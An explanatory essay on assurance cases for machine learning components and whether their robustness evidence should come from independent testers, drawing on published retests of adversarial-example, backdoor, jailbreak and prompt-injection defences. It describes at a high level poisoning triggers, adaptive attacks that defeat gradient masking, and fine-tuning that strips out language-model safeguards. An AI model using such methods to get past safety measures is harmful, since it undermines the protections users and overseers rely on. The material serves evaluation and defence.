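# Should assurance cases for machine learning components require independent robustness testing?

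## What is an assurance case for a machine learning component, and where does robustness testing fit in?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case if the property is safety and a security case if the property is resistance to attack. Rules for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

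Developers now also write such cases for machine learning (ML) components. An ML component is a part of a larger system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a small firm might supply a vehicle maker with a classifier that takes camera images of road signs and returns labels such as "stop" or "30 mph". If somebody may want to fool the classifier, the vehicle maker needs evidence of how well it withstands attack. That evidence comes from robustness testing, in which a tester attacks the classifier and counts how often it fails. The tester usually works for the developer, and the dispute is over whether a standard, a regulator or a customer should require a tester from outside the developer.

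### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, build a case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. Evidence is factual material, such as a test report, a log or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim such as "the classifier is adequately secure" is too vague for any single test to settle, so the person writing the case breaks it into narrower sub-claims until a document or measurement can directly support each of the lowest-level ones.

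Most authors draw an assurance case as a diagram, usually in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the shapes. A rectangle, or "goal", holds a claim. A circle, or "solution", points to an item of evidence. A parallelogram, or "strategy", explains why the claims below it are enough to support the claim above. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. The broadest claim sits at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and the rules forbid loops, so no claim can support itself. An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it. This matters in a security case because an assumption made near the top about the attacker limits what every test result below it can show.

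The Assurance Case Working Group warns that GSN only documents an argument, and that readers must judge for themselves whether it is true. Readers therefore need a way to record their doubts. A stated reason to doubt a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence is called a "defeater". Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give a reason to stop relying on the support offered for it. Their examples of sources of doubt include thin test coverage and the personal bias of whoever built the case. In GSN, a reader draws a challenge as a dashed arrow and, if it succeeds, puts a cross over the part it defeats.

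According to the Assurance Case Working Group, reviewers too easily challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference drawn from it. Robustness testing is especially prone to faulty inferences. A developer can run a set of attacks competently and report the results honestly, and the conclusion drawn from them can still be wrong.

### Where AMLAS puts the test evidence

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from York, provides some of the guidance on which tests to run that an argument diagram lacks. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in the blanks in a GSN pattern. The full process yields 34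 items of evidence, by the count in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an ML component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system.

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a stop sign detector, a component much like the firm's. They start from the vehicle's requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. They translate these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 on a standard detection score. To meet the robustness requirement, the detector must reach the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

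Test evidence enters the assurance case at stage five, verification. By then the developer has trained the model on one set of images and used another to choose among candidates. The verification result comes from a third set, which the development team has never seen. In the GSN pattern, that result appears in a circle beneath the claim that the model meets its requirement on the test data. Neighbouring claims are that the test data are adequate, that the test platform resembles the real one, and that verification was independent of development. The developer can add a formal proof where one is mathematically possible. Paterson and colleagues sketch a curve of the score against fog density and find the density at which the score drops below 0.90. If ordinary fog stays below that density, the developer can argue that the requirement holds.

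So AMLAS already contains a claim about independence. Its main purpose is to keep data apart. Hawkins and colleagues worry that developers who can see the verification images will patch those particular images and neglect the general problem. An earlier version of the process, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, gives the job to a separate assurance team, which collects difficult and rare cases and withholds them until the model is final. How far apart the two teams should stand depends on how critical the model is, and Hawkins and colleagues allow for separation at the level of whole organisations. (Other standards draw the line in different places.)

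The robustness requirements in the worked example concern weather, light and dirt. Hawkins and colleagues bring up deliberate attack at stage six, where they list "adversarial behaviours" beside sensor noise as a source of bad inputs that the wider system must be designed to handle. A firm that wants to argue security has to extend the method, and adding another hidden set of images is not enough. Who runs the test matters more for attacks than for weather, because the outcome of an attack depends on the attacker's skill and effort.

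### What counts as an attack

Two kinds of attack matter for the road-sign classifier. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the trained model gets it wrong, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or process so that the finished model misbehaves. An intruder might add a few hundred pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow square, all with the label "60 mph". The finished classifier could then read every ordinary sign correctly but fail whenever a yellow square appears, and a test on ordinary signs would miss the problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for NIST, the American standards institute, includes both kinds. According to the OECD's summary, it also covers privacy attacks on models that predict or classify, but these have little to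 do with misread signs.

No component resists every attack, so a security claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment would. For the firm, the attacker's goal might be to make the component misread a sign in any way, using stickers that cover at most a tenth of the sign's face. Carlini and colleagues follow a long-standing rule of cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This leads to a "white-box" setting, in which the attacker can inspect the model's weights, whereas a "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and colleagues also concede that road-sign attacks may be rarer in life than in the literature,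 since few people stand to gain money from harming self-driving cars. The assurance case therefore needs to justify its threat model too.

Within the threat model, the tests that count are adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Many attack programs search for harmful inputs by following the model's gradients, which measure how each small change to the input changes the output. Some defences scramble those gradients, so the program fails to find harmful inputs that still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can recover a usable direction by querying the model or by having the program optimise a different quantity. This is why Carlini and colleagues put so little value on ready-made attacks at their default settings, which designers tuned against older defences.

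### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it from above

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under the worst change the threat model allows. Let the test set hold $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\Delta$ the set of allowed changes, including no change at all. In line with the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for their public ranking of defences,

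$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as wrong if even one change causes the classifier to misclassify it.

The set $\Delta$ is far too large to search in full. Even when it contains only small changes to pixel values, the exact calculation is NP-hard for networks with a single layer, which in practice puts it out of reach for a realistic model. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An evaluator therefore runs a finite set $A$ of attacks. Each attack $a$ searches for a harmful change and returns its best attempt, $\delta_a(x_i)$, which belongs to $\Delta$. The evaluator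 then reports

$$\mathrm{RA}_A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}(f).$$

The inequality holds because the attacks try only a few members of $\Delta$ for each image, and the minimum over a few members cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them. Since this is true for every image, it is true for the average. Adding another attack can therefore only lower the reported figure or leave it unchanged. The two sides are equal only if the attacks have broken every image that some allowed change could break, and the attack results alone are not enough to tell whether they have.

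Suppose the firm tests its classifier on 1,000 signs. Without any attack, the classifier reads 960 correctly. The firm's attacks break 110 of those, so it reports a robust accuracy of 85%. On this evidence, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 85%. Next month, somebody with a better attack breaks another 200 signs and reports 65%, even though both parties calculated their figures correctly.

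The result also depends on how the evaluator combines attacks. If two attacks each break 100 signs, with no signs in common, accuracy is 86% under either attack alone and 76% under both. Only the lower figure fits the definition, so Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to take the worst result for each image.

Sometimes no known attack lowers the bound much further. The leading model for one set of small photographs in *RobustBench* scored 92.23% without attack and 66.58% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best result from any other known attack was 66.56%. But *RobustBench* includes only models of a kind on which standard attacks tend to work. It excludes, among others, models with random steps or useless gradients, and a supplier's defence may be of an excluded kind.

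Some methods also give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change to a given image can alter the model's answer. Such a proof covers every attack within the limit, including those nobody has thought of. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) emphasises that a score from attacks guarantees accuracy only against the attacks in the test. However, the proven lower bound is often far below the true figure, and it usually concerns tiny changes to pixels. Hawkins and colleagues remark that a user learns little about rain from a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06. The vehicle maker would learn about as little from it about stickers. For most components, the assurance case therefore relies on testing with attacks.

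### The road-sign case written out

The firm can now use these terms to state its security case. The figures are invented, and a real threshold would depend on the rest of the vehicle. For example, a vehicle with a map that also records stop signs would rely less on the classifier.

- Top claim: the classifier meets the vehicle maker's security requirements against any attacker who fits the threat model.
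  - Evasion claim: robust accuracy on the 1,000 test signs is at least 80% when the attacker may cover up to a tenth of each sign.
    - Evidence: the firm's attack report, with a measured figure of 85%, a list of the attacks and their settings.
    - Defeater: "the developer's attacks were too weak."
  - Poisoning claim: nobody has tampered with the training data or the training process in a way that makes the finished classifier misbehave.
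    - Evidence: records of where each image came from, access logs for the training machines, and the results of a search for hidden triggers.

The defeater is an undercutting one. A measured robust accuracy of 85% is not a good reason to believe the true figure is at least 80%, because the measurement gives only an upper bound and the claim needs a lower one. The true figure could still be 80% or higher. In GSN, the dashed arrow should therefore point at the line between the attack report and the evasion claim, not at the report itself. If somebody then finds a sticker pattern that lowers the figure to 65%, the doubt becomes a rebuttal and the claim is refuted. If capable people try hard to find one and fail, the doubt shrinks, though nobody can calculate exactly by how much, and it can return. Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial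 Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, drew GSN cases of this sort for large language models, including the counter-claims. They expect some attacks to succeed, so they want developers to revise the argument as new attacks appear.

### Three outside roles, and the question

"Independent review" of such a case can mean any of three jobs. An evaluator attacks the component to measure its robustness, which at the road-sign firm would mean trying out stickers. An assessor judges whether the assurance case as a whole is sound, including whether 80% is the right threshold and whether the two sub-claims together establish the top claim. An auditor checks the developer's conduct and records against rules or the developer's own promises, and would check whether the firm left unflattering attack runs out of its report. One organisation can do more than one of these jobs, but doing one does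 not replace the others. For example, an outside assessor who reads the firm's attack report can see that the list of attacks is short, but would have to run more attacks to learn what a longer list would have found.

The question is whether an assurance case for an ML component that someone may attack should be accepted only if its robustness evidence comes from an evaluator independent of the developer. Evaluators are independent to the degree that they are not managed or funded by the developer and do not share its interest in the result. Under this rule, the vehicle maker would have to reject the firm's case even if the firm's own attacks were excellent.

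The case for requiring independent robustness testing is that developers have an interest in reporting a high robustness figure, weak attacks easily produce one, and, as Carlini and colleagues observe, others soon found faults in most developers' evaluations of their own defences. But an outsider's attacks also give only an upper bound on robustness, and outsiders may lack the necessary access and knowledge. Evaluators paid by developers also have an incentive to favour them, and the requirement would be costly for small suppliers. Arrangements short of a full mandate may provide some of the benefit.

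## How far do developers' own robustness results hold up when others test them?

The robustness figures developers report for their own models usually fall when someone else tests the same models. In one large sample, most fell by only a few percentage points, but in others almost none of the claims held up.

The evidence comes mainly from academic research. One group publishes a defence, which is any method for making a model harder to attack, and reports how well it withstood the group's own attacks. A second group then attacks the defence and publishes its own figure. The first group is in roughly the same position as the road-sign firm, since it built what it is testing and wants it to work.

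### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Many early defences were detectors, which try to spot altered images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They first used a strong general-purpose attack that took no account of the detector, and six detectors did much worse than their developers had believed. They then wrote an attack for each detector. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

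One of the detectors had caught 99% of the images altered by simple attacks. Against the stronger general-purpose attack, the best copy Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. They found this detector hard to train, so part of the gap may come from a poor copy. Another detector worked only because the border pixels in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks changed them slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the difference between altered and ordinary images disappeared.

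Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested the defences from all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attack without offering a proof. They kept to each paper's own threat model, so they tested only what the developers had claimed. Seven of the nine defences scrambled the gradients that attacks follow, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

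One of the broken defences converted each pixel's brightness into a string of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with extra training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues got the same 80% with the developers' attack, but 30% with their own. The accuracy of another defence, which resized and padded each image at random, fell from 32.8% to zero. Its developers had considered a stronger attack that would cover many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

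In the largest retest, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack is the set of four attacks behind the *RobustBench* ranking. It has no settings to tune, so its result depends little on the skill of the person who runs it. Of the 49 models without random components, all but one scored lower than their developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, but the median was about four points. Models with random components did worse, with seven of nine losing more than 10 points.

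These numbers give the vehicle maker a rough idea of what to expect. The road-sign firm reported 85% against a requirement of 80%, so its classifier can lose five points and still meet the requirement. Of the 46 models without random components that Croce and Hein list in the body of their paper, 19 lost more than five points. The firm's classifier is not a random draw from that list, but a five-point margin looks thin if the classifier has been tested only with the firm's own attacks.

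By 2020, most developers had acted on the earlier criticism. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and got past all of them. By their account, three of the papers contained no explicit adaptive test, but most of the others included one. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

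The size of the drop varied. A defence that trains several networks on differently coded labels fell from 57% to under 5%. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, which switches off all but the most active units in each layer, fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. A third, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the same model's score without the defence. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

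Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a model with k-Winners-Take-All, the model still scored 18.5%, compared with 0.16% under a hand-built attack. A rule that required only a standard set of attacks would therefore miss some serious weaknesses, whoever ran them.

### One defence worked through

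Ensemble Diversity, another of the thirteen, shows that a test can include many attacks and still be weak. The defence trains several networks together to rank the wrong answers differently. This is meant to make an altered image that fools one network less likely to fool the rest. Its developers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

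Three of the attacks on their list were close variants of one method, projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from an image $x_0$ with correct label $y$, PGD repeats the step

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. $\mathrm{Proj}$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the limit $\epsilon$ from its original value.

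The developers used ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$, which can move a pixel by at most $\epsilon$ in total. An attack that starts from the original image can therefore move a pixel to the edge of the allowed range only if every step moves it in the same direction. An attack that starts from a random point inside the range may begin up to $2\epsilon$ from the best position, which is too far to reach in ten steps.

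Tramèr and colleagues suspected from the published results that the attacks had stopped too early. The defence appeared to beat the best adversarially trained model at one attack strength, 30.4% to 27.8%, which they thought unlikely. The attack with a random start also did worse than the one without, although a random start usually helps. They gradually strengthened the attack, using the developers' code and the networks the developers had trained.

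| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As the developers ran it | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each image | 7% |
| A second attack of a different kind | 5% |
| Second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

About 38 of the 48 points disappeared when Tramèr and colleagues changed two settings of an attack that the developers had already run. Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which is how an evaluator can tell that it has reached its limit. Removing the final seven points required a different algorithm, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model already misreads and moves it back towards the original. That algorithm did not exist when the developers published, so even a very careful test by them would probably have produced a figure of about 7%.

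### A reported figure that nearly held

Adversarial training, in the version that Madry and colleagues published at the same 2018 conference, has a much better record. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. In symbols, training looks for the model weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

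The inner maximum is the worst change the threat model allows, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum trains the model to perform as well as possible against that change.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims in Madry and colleagues' paper. Croce and Hein later lowered its figures for accuracy under attack from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The original figures were sound partly because Madry and colleagues had run the checks that reveal scrambled gradients. For example, an attack of many small steps should do better than a single large step, and an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. If either check fails, the attack is at fault. These checks take few resources, and the road-sign firm could run them itself.

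A low reported robustness figure can be a sign of careful testing. In Croce and Hein's sample, one developer reported 66.9% on CIFAR-10 for a model that scored 26.93% when retested. A customer who compared that claim with the 47.04% that Madry and colleagues reported would have picked the much weaker model. Madry and colleagues' defence was one of two that survived the 2018 retest. The developers of the other had also reported a low figure, about 16%, because they had used a strong attack.

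Adversarial training still gives only limited protection against kinds of change that were not part of the training, and later work has found that some of its variants were weakly tested. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews this literature and offers a testing tool, reports that a variant called TRADES can make gradient attacks unreliable at particular training settings. Defences with proofs of robustness are not an easy substitute because they take a lot of extra computing power to run, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

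### Language models, poisoning and other attacks

Researchers who moved on to large language models repeated many of the old mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences, some against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids, and others against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which most of the defences' original papers had reported as near zero, often against a fixed list of old attacks.

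The re-testers attacked each of the twelve defences with the method they thought most likely to work, choosing from several kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 96%, compared with a reported 2%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters, let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of cases where both methods were tried, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

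Part of this gap comes from assuming a stronger attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing power and gave the search program the filters' confidence scores. One defence, MELON, relies partly on a prompt that the attacker does not know. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. The 76% figure is the fairer test of a claim that assumes secrecy, but it is still high. Athalye and colleagues kept to each developer's threat model, so all of the drop they found reflects weaknesses in the original tests.

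Researchers have retested fewer defences against poisoning. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoors, which are hidden faults like the one triggered by the yellow square in the road-sign example. Developers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs. Hardly any developers had tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 representative defences. Contrary to the published claims, the defences performed much worse on harder data and against stealthier attacks. If the road-sign firm has tried its search for hidden triggers only on simple images with obvious triggers, a clean result is weak evidence that its model has no backdoor.

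In a related attack, anyone who downloads a language model's weights can strip out its safeguards by training it further on harmful examples. Several research groups have proposed defences, which they usually test against an attacker who trains for a fixed time. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran this attack on six such defences and four models for three passes through the harmful data. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The defences varied in strength, and one kept harmfulness low on one of the models.

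The pattern also extends to privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) concerns attacks that reconstruct private training data from a finished model. Developers had again tested their defences using fixed attacks with fixed settings, and attacks with simple changes to suit each defence recovered substantially more data.

### Which defences get retested

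Published re-tests can make developers' robustness results look less reliable than they are, because researchers choose which defences to attack. They have good reason to start with defences they suspect are flawed, and a researcher who attacks a defence for a month without success seldom publishes the result. Unsuccessful attacks on sound defences may therefore be missing from the literature.

The studies differ in how exposed they are to selection bias. Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible paper at one conference and reported the two defences they failed to break. Croce and Hein drew on a wider range of papers, but several developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so it is unknown how those models would have scored. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out those they expected to fail in the same way as another. They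 published the results for all thirteen of their initial choices, so they did not drop any that held up. But because they chose the defences this way, their thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate among all defences.

Most of these developers were academics proposing new defences, which are easier to publish if their robustness figures are high. Published figures may therefore be more inflated than those of a supplier who uses an established method such as adversarial training. But a supplier who trains twenty versions of a classifier and ships the one with the best score is selecting for high figures in much the same way. There is little direct evidence on commercial components. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no deployed system that relied on the thirteen defences they tested. Nasr and colleagues tested one commercial product, Google's Model Armor filter, and bypassed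 it more than 90% of the time.

### Independence, skill or effort?

None of these studies compares an inside team with an outside team of equal skill and budget. Many of the outside re-testers were also attack specialists. They often worked harder on the attack than the developers had, and they designed it for the specific defence they were testing. They also tested later, sometimes with better tools. Any of these differences could explain why they got lower figures.

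Much of the evidence suggests that differences in effort and method explain why robustness figures fall on retesting. In the Ensemble Diversity case, most of the drop came from running the developers' own attack with larger steps and for longer. Zloczower and colleagues likewise changed only how long the attacker trained. Of the 49 models Croce and Hein tested, only one had a figure that did not fall. Its developers had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack. They had reported 52.81%, and Croce and Hein got 52.84%.

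The test method can change robustness results even when the same people run the test. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in which an automated attacker adjusts its approach each round based on a language model's responses. When they kept the attackers, models and scoring the same but counted only the first round, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time. A one-round test would have made the models look almost perfectly safe, regardless of who ran it.

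Outsiders can also test badly. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on one of the ten detectors they tested failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They realised they had chosen a poor quantity for the attack to optimise, and replaced it. An outside evaluator with a fixed fee and only a week might have stopped after the first attack and reported that the detector worked fairly well.

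Differences in expertise don't fully explain the gap either. David Wagner co-wrote the retests of 2017 and 2018, and few people know more about how such evaluations go wrong. Yet two defences he later co-wrote, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, failed almost completely in the 2025 retest. This may be because stronger attacks on language models were developed later. People may also test their own work differently, even when they know the pitfalls. A developer can stop when the figure looks good, whereas someone trying to break a defence tends to stop only when it breaks or the budget runs out. The developers could have run many of the successful attacks themselves but did not. Nasr and colleagues remark that the people who propose a defence are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known techniques to beat the thirteen defences they tested.

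The re-testers were not always complete outsiders. Chawin Sitawarin, another of StruQ's developers, was a main contributor to the 2025 retest that broke it. That study also took its version of a defence called Prompt Sandwiching from earlier work by Sander Schulhoff, who organised the human contest. Nine of the fourteen people listed on the version of Nasr and colleagues' paper that USENIX Security published in 2026 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of them were independent of the defences they attacked, but not of the AI industry. A rule requiring complete separation from the industry would have excluded some of the people who produced the best evidence against developers' claims.

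Separating the causes would require giving two equally skilled teams the same component, access and budget, with only one team working for the developer. Without such a comparison, the vehicle maker has good grounds to reject a short test that uses ready-made attacks, but much weaker grounds to reject a long, well-designed test just because the firm's own staff ran it.

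## How much does an independent test prove, given that testing is never complete?

A component that passes an independent test is more likely to be robust than one that passes only its developer's test. How much more likely depends on how often each test passes weak components, and on whether both tests pass the same weak ones.

### A thousand components, two tests

In an example with invented figures, developers submit 1,000 ML components, each with a claim like the road-sign firm's, that robust accuracy is at least 80%. The claim is true of 200 components (the robust ones) and false of the other 800 (the weak ones). The developers' own tests pass 95% of the robust components and 70% of the weak ones. An independent evaluator then tests the components that passed, and passes 90% of the robust ones and 15% of the weak ones.

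| Stage | Robust | Weak | Chance that a remaining component is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Passed the developer's test | 190 | 560 | 25% |
| Passed both tests | 171 | 84 | 67% |

The independent test rejects 476 of the 560 weak components that the customer would otherwise have accepted as robust. It also rejects 19 robust components. A third of the components that pass both tests are still weak.

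Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Let $R$ and $W$ stand for robust and weak, $D$ for a pass on the developer's test and $I$ for a pass on the independent one. Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid D,I)}{P(W\mid D,I)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(D\mid R)}{P(D\mid W)}\times\frac{P(I\mid R,D)}{P(I\mid W,D)}=\frac{200}{800}\times\frac{0.95}{0.70}\times\frac{0.90}{0.15}\approx 2.04.$$

Odds of 2.04 to 1 are a probability of 67%. The second and third fractions each divide the rate at which robust components pass a test by the rate at which weak ones do. The developer's test multiplies the odds by only 1.36, while the independent test multiplies them by 6. The formula has no term for who employs the evaluator, so the customer would learn just as much if the developers ran an equally demanding second test and reported it honestly.

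The last fraction includes only components that have already passed the developer's test. If the evaluator just reruns the developer's attacks on the same images with the same settings, nearly all of these components will pass again. Suppose 99% of the robust ones and 97% of the weak ones do. The chance that an accepted component is robust then rises only from 25.3% to 25.7%. A rerun can expose an invented or miscopied figure, so it would be worth more if dishonest reports were common. But a customer who mistook the rerun for a fresh test would use the original pass rates of 95% and 70% and wrongly calculate a 32% chance.

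Partial overlap also weakens the evidence. Suppose the evaluator measured its 15% pass rate on weak components in general, so that 120 of the 800 would pass. In the worst case, all 120 are among the 560 that got past the developers. The customer would then accept 120 weak components instead of 84, and the 67% would drop to 59%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, gives the general rule that one cannot multiply the error rates of two checkers that fail in the same ways.

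The result also depends on how many of the 1,000 components were robust to begin with. If 800 were, a component that passed the developers' tests would have an 84% chance of being robust, and passing the second test as well would raise that to 97%. If only 20 were, a component that passed both tests would have a 14% chance. Nobody knows the true proportion for commercial components, or how many weak ones a given evaluator lets through.

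### When two passes share a weakness

Safety engineers call a case with two separate lines of support a two-legged argument. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out mathematically what the second leg adds. In their example, the argument must support the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The testing leg is thousands of runs without a failure, and the verification leg is a proof that the software meets its specification.

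Either leg, testing or proof, can be unsound without any visible sign. Testers rely on an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each response was correct, and a faulty oracle can miss failures. A proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. These two faults tend to occur together, because a misunderstanding of what the system should do can lead people to get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

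Littlewood and Wright start from an expert's beliefs and calculate the "doubt", the probability that the claim is false despite clean results. In one example, testing alone or proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014. With other beliefs, testing leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding the proof lowers it only to 0.062.

Dependence between the legs can matter more than the strength of each one. In another of their calculations, the expert gives the specification a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is about 0.0002 if the oracle is always sound when the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as large, if the oracle is always wrong then too.

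In a robustness test, the threat model serves as the specification, and the script that decides whether an attack succeeded serves as the oracle. If the evaluator uses the vehicle maker's threat model, which covers only stickers, and real attackers use a projector, both will pass a classifier that they should reject. They may also share test images, attack software and ideas about which attacks are worth trying. Littlewood and Wright remark that the legs of some arguments differ only in the people involved, which may protect against identical human mistakes. A customer who requires an outside evaluator but doesn't specify a method may get only that protection.

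Adding a second leg can lower confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 10,006 clean tests raise an expert's confidence in the claim from 0.80 to 0.9996, and a successful proof alone raises it to 0.966. With both, it is 0.967, lower than with the tests alone. In this example, few systems could pass verification against a correct specification, but any system would pass against a wrong one. A successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and a system built to a wrong specification is more likely to fail.

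Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs behind this example look unrealistic, and take no position on whether real experts hold them. But robustness testers face the same problem when a classifier withstands an attack that can change the input by any amount, because that result suggests the test is faulty. A second perfect score from the same software should make the vehicle maker more suspicious.

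Varied evidence is still worth seeking. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds high confidence hard to justify even for a small part of a case, and suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might help. The road-sign firm could have one team use gradients to search for failures and another test printed stickers on a track, and could add a proof for whatever changes a proof can cover.

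### What a run of failed attacks establishes

Suppose an evaluator makes $n$ attempts to fool the classifier and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

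After 300 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Greater confidence requires more attempts. Littlewood and Wright use 4,602 tests without a failure in several examples because, with a perfect oracle and no strong prior opinion, that many give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

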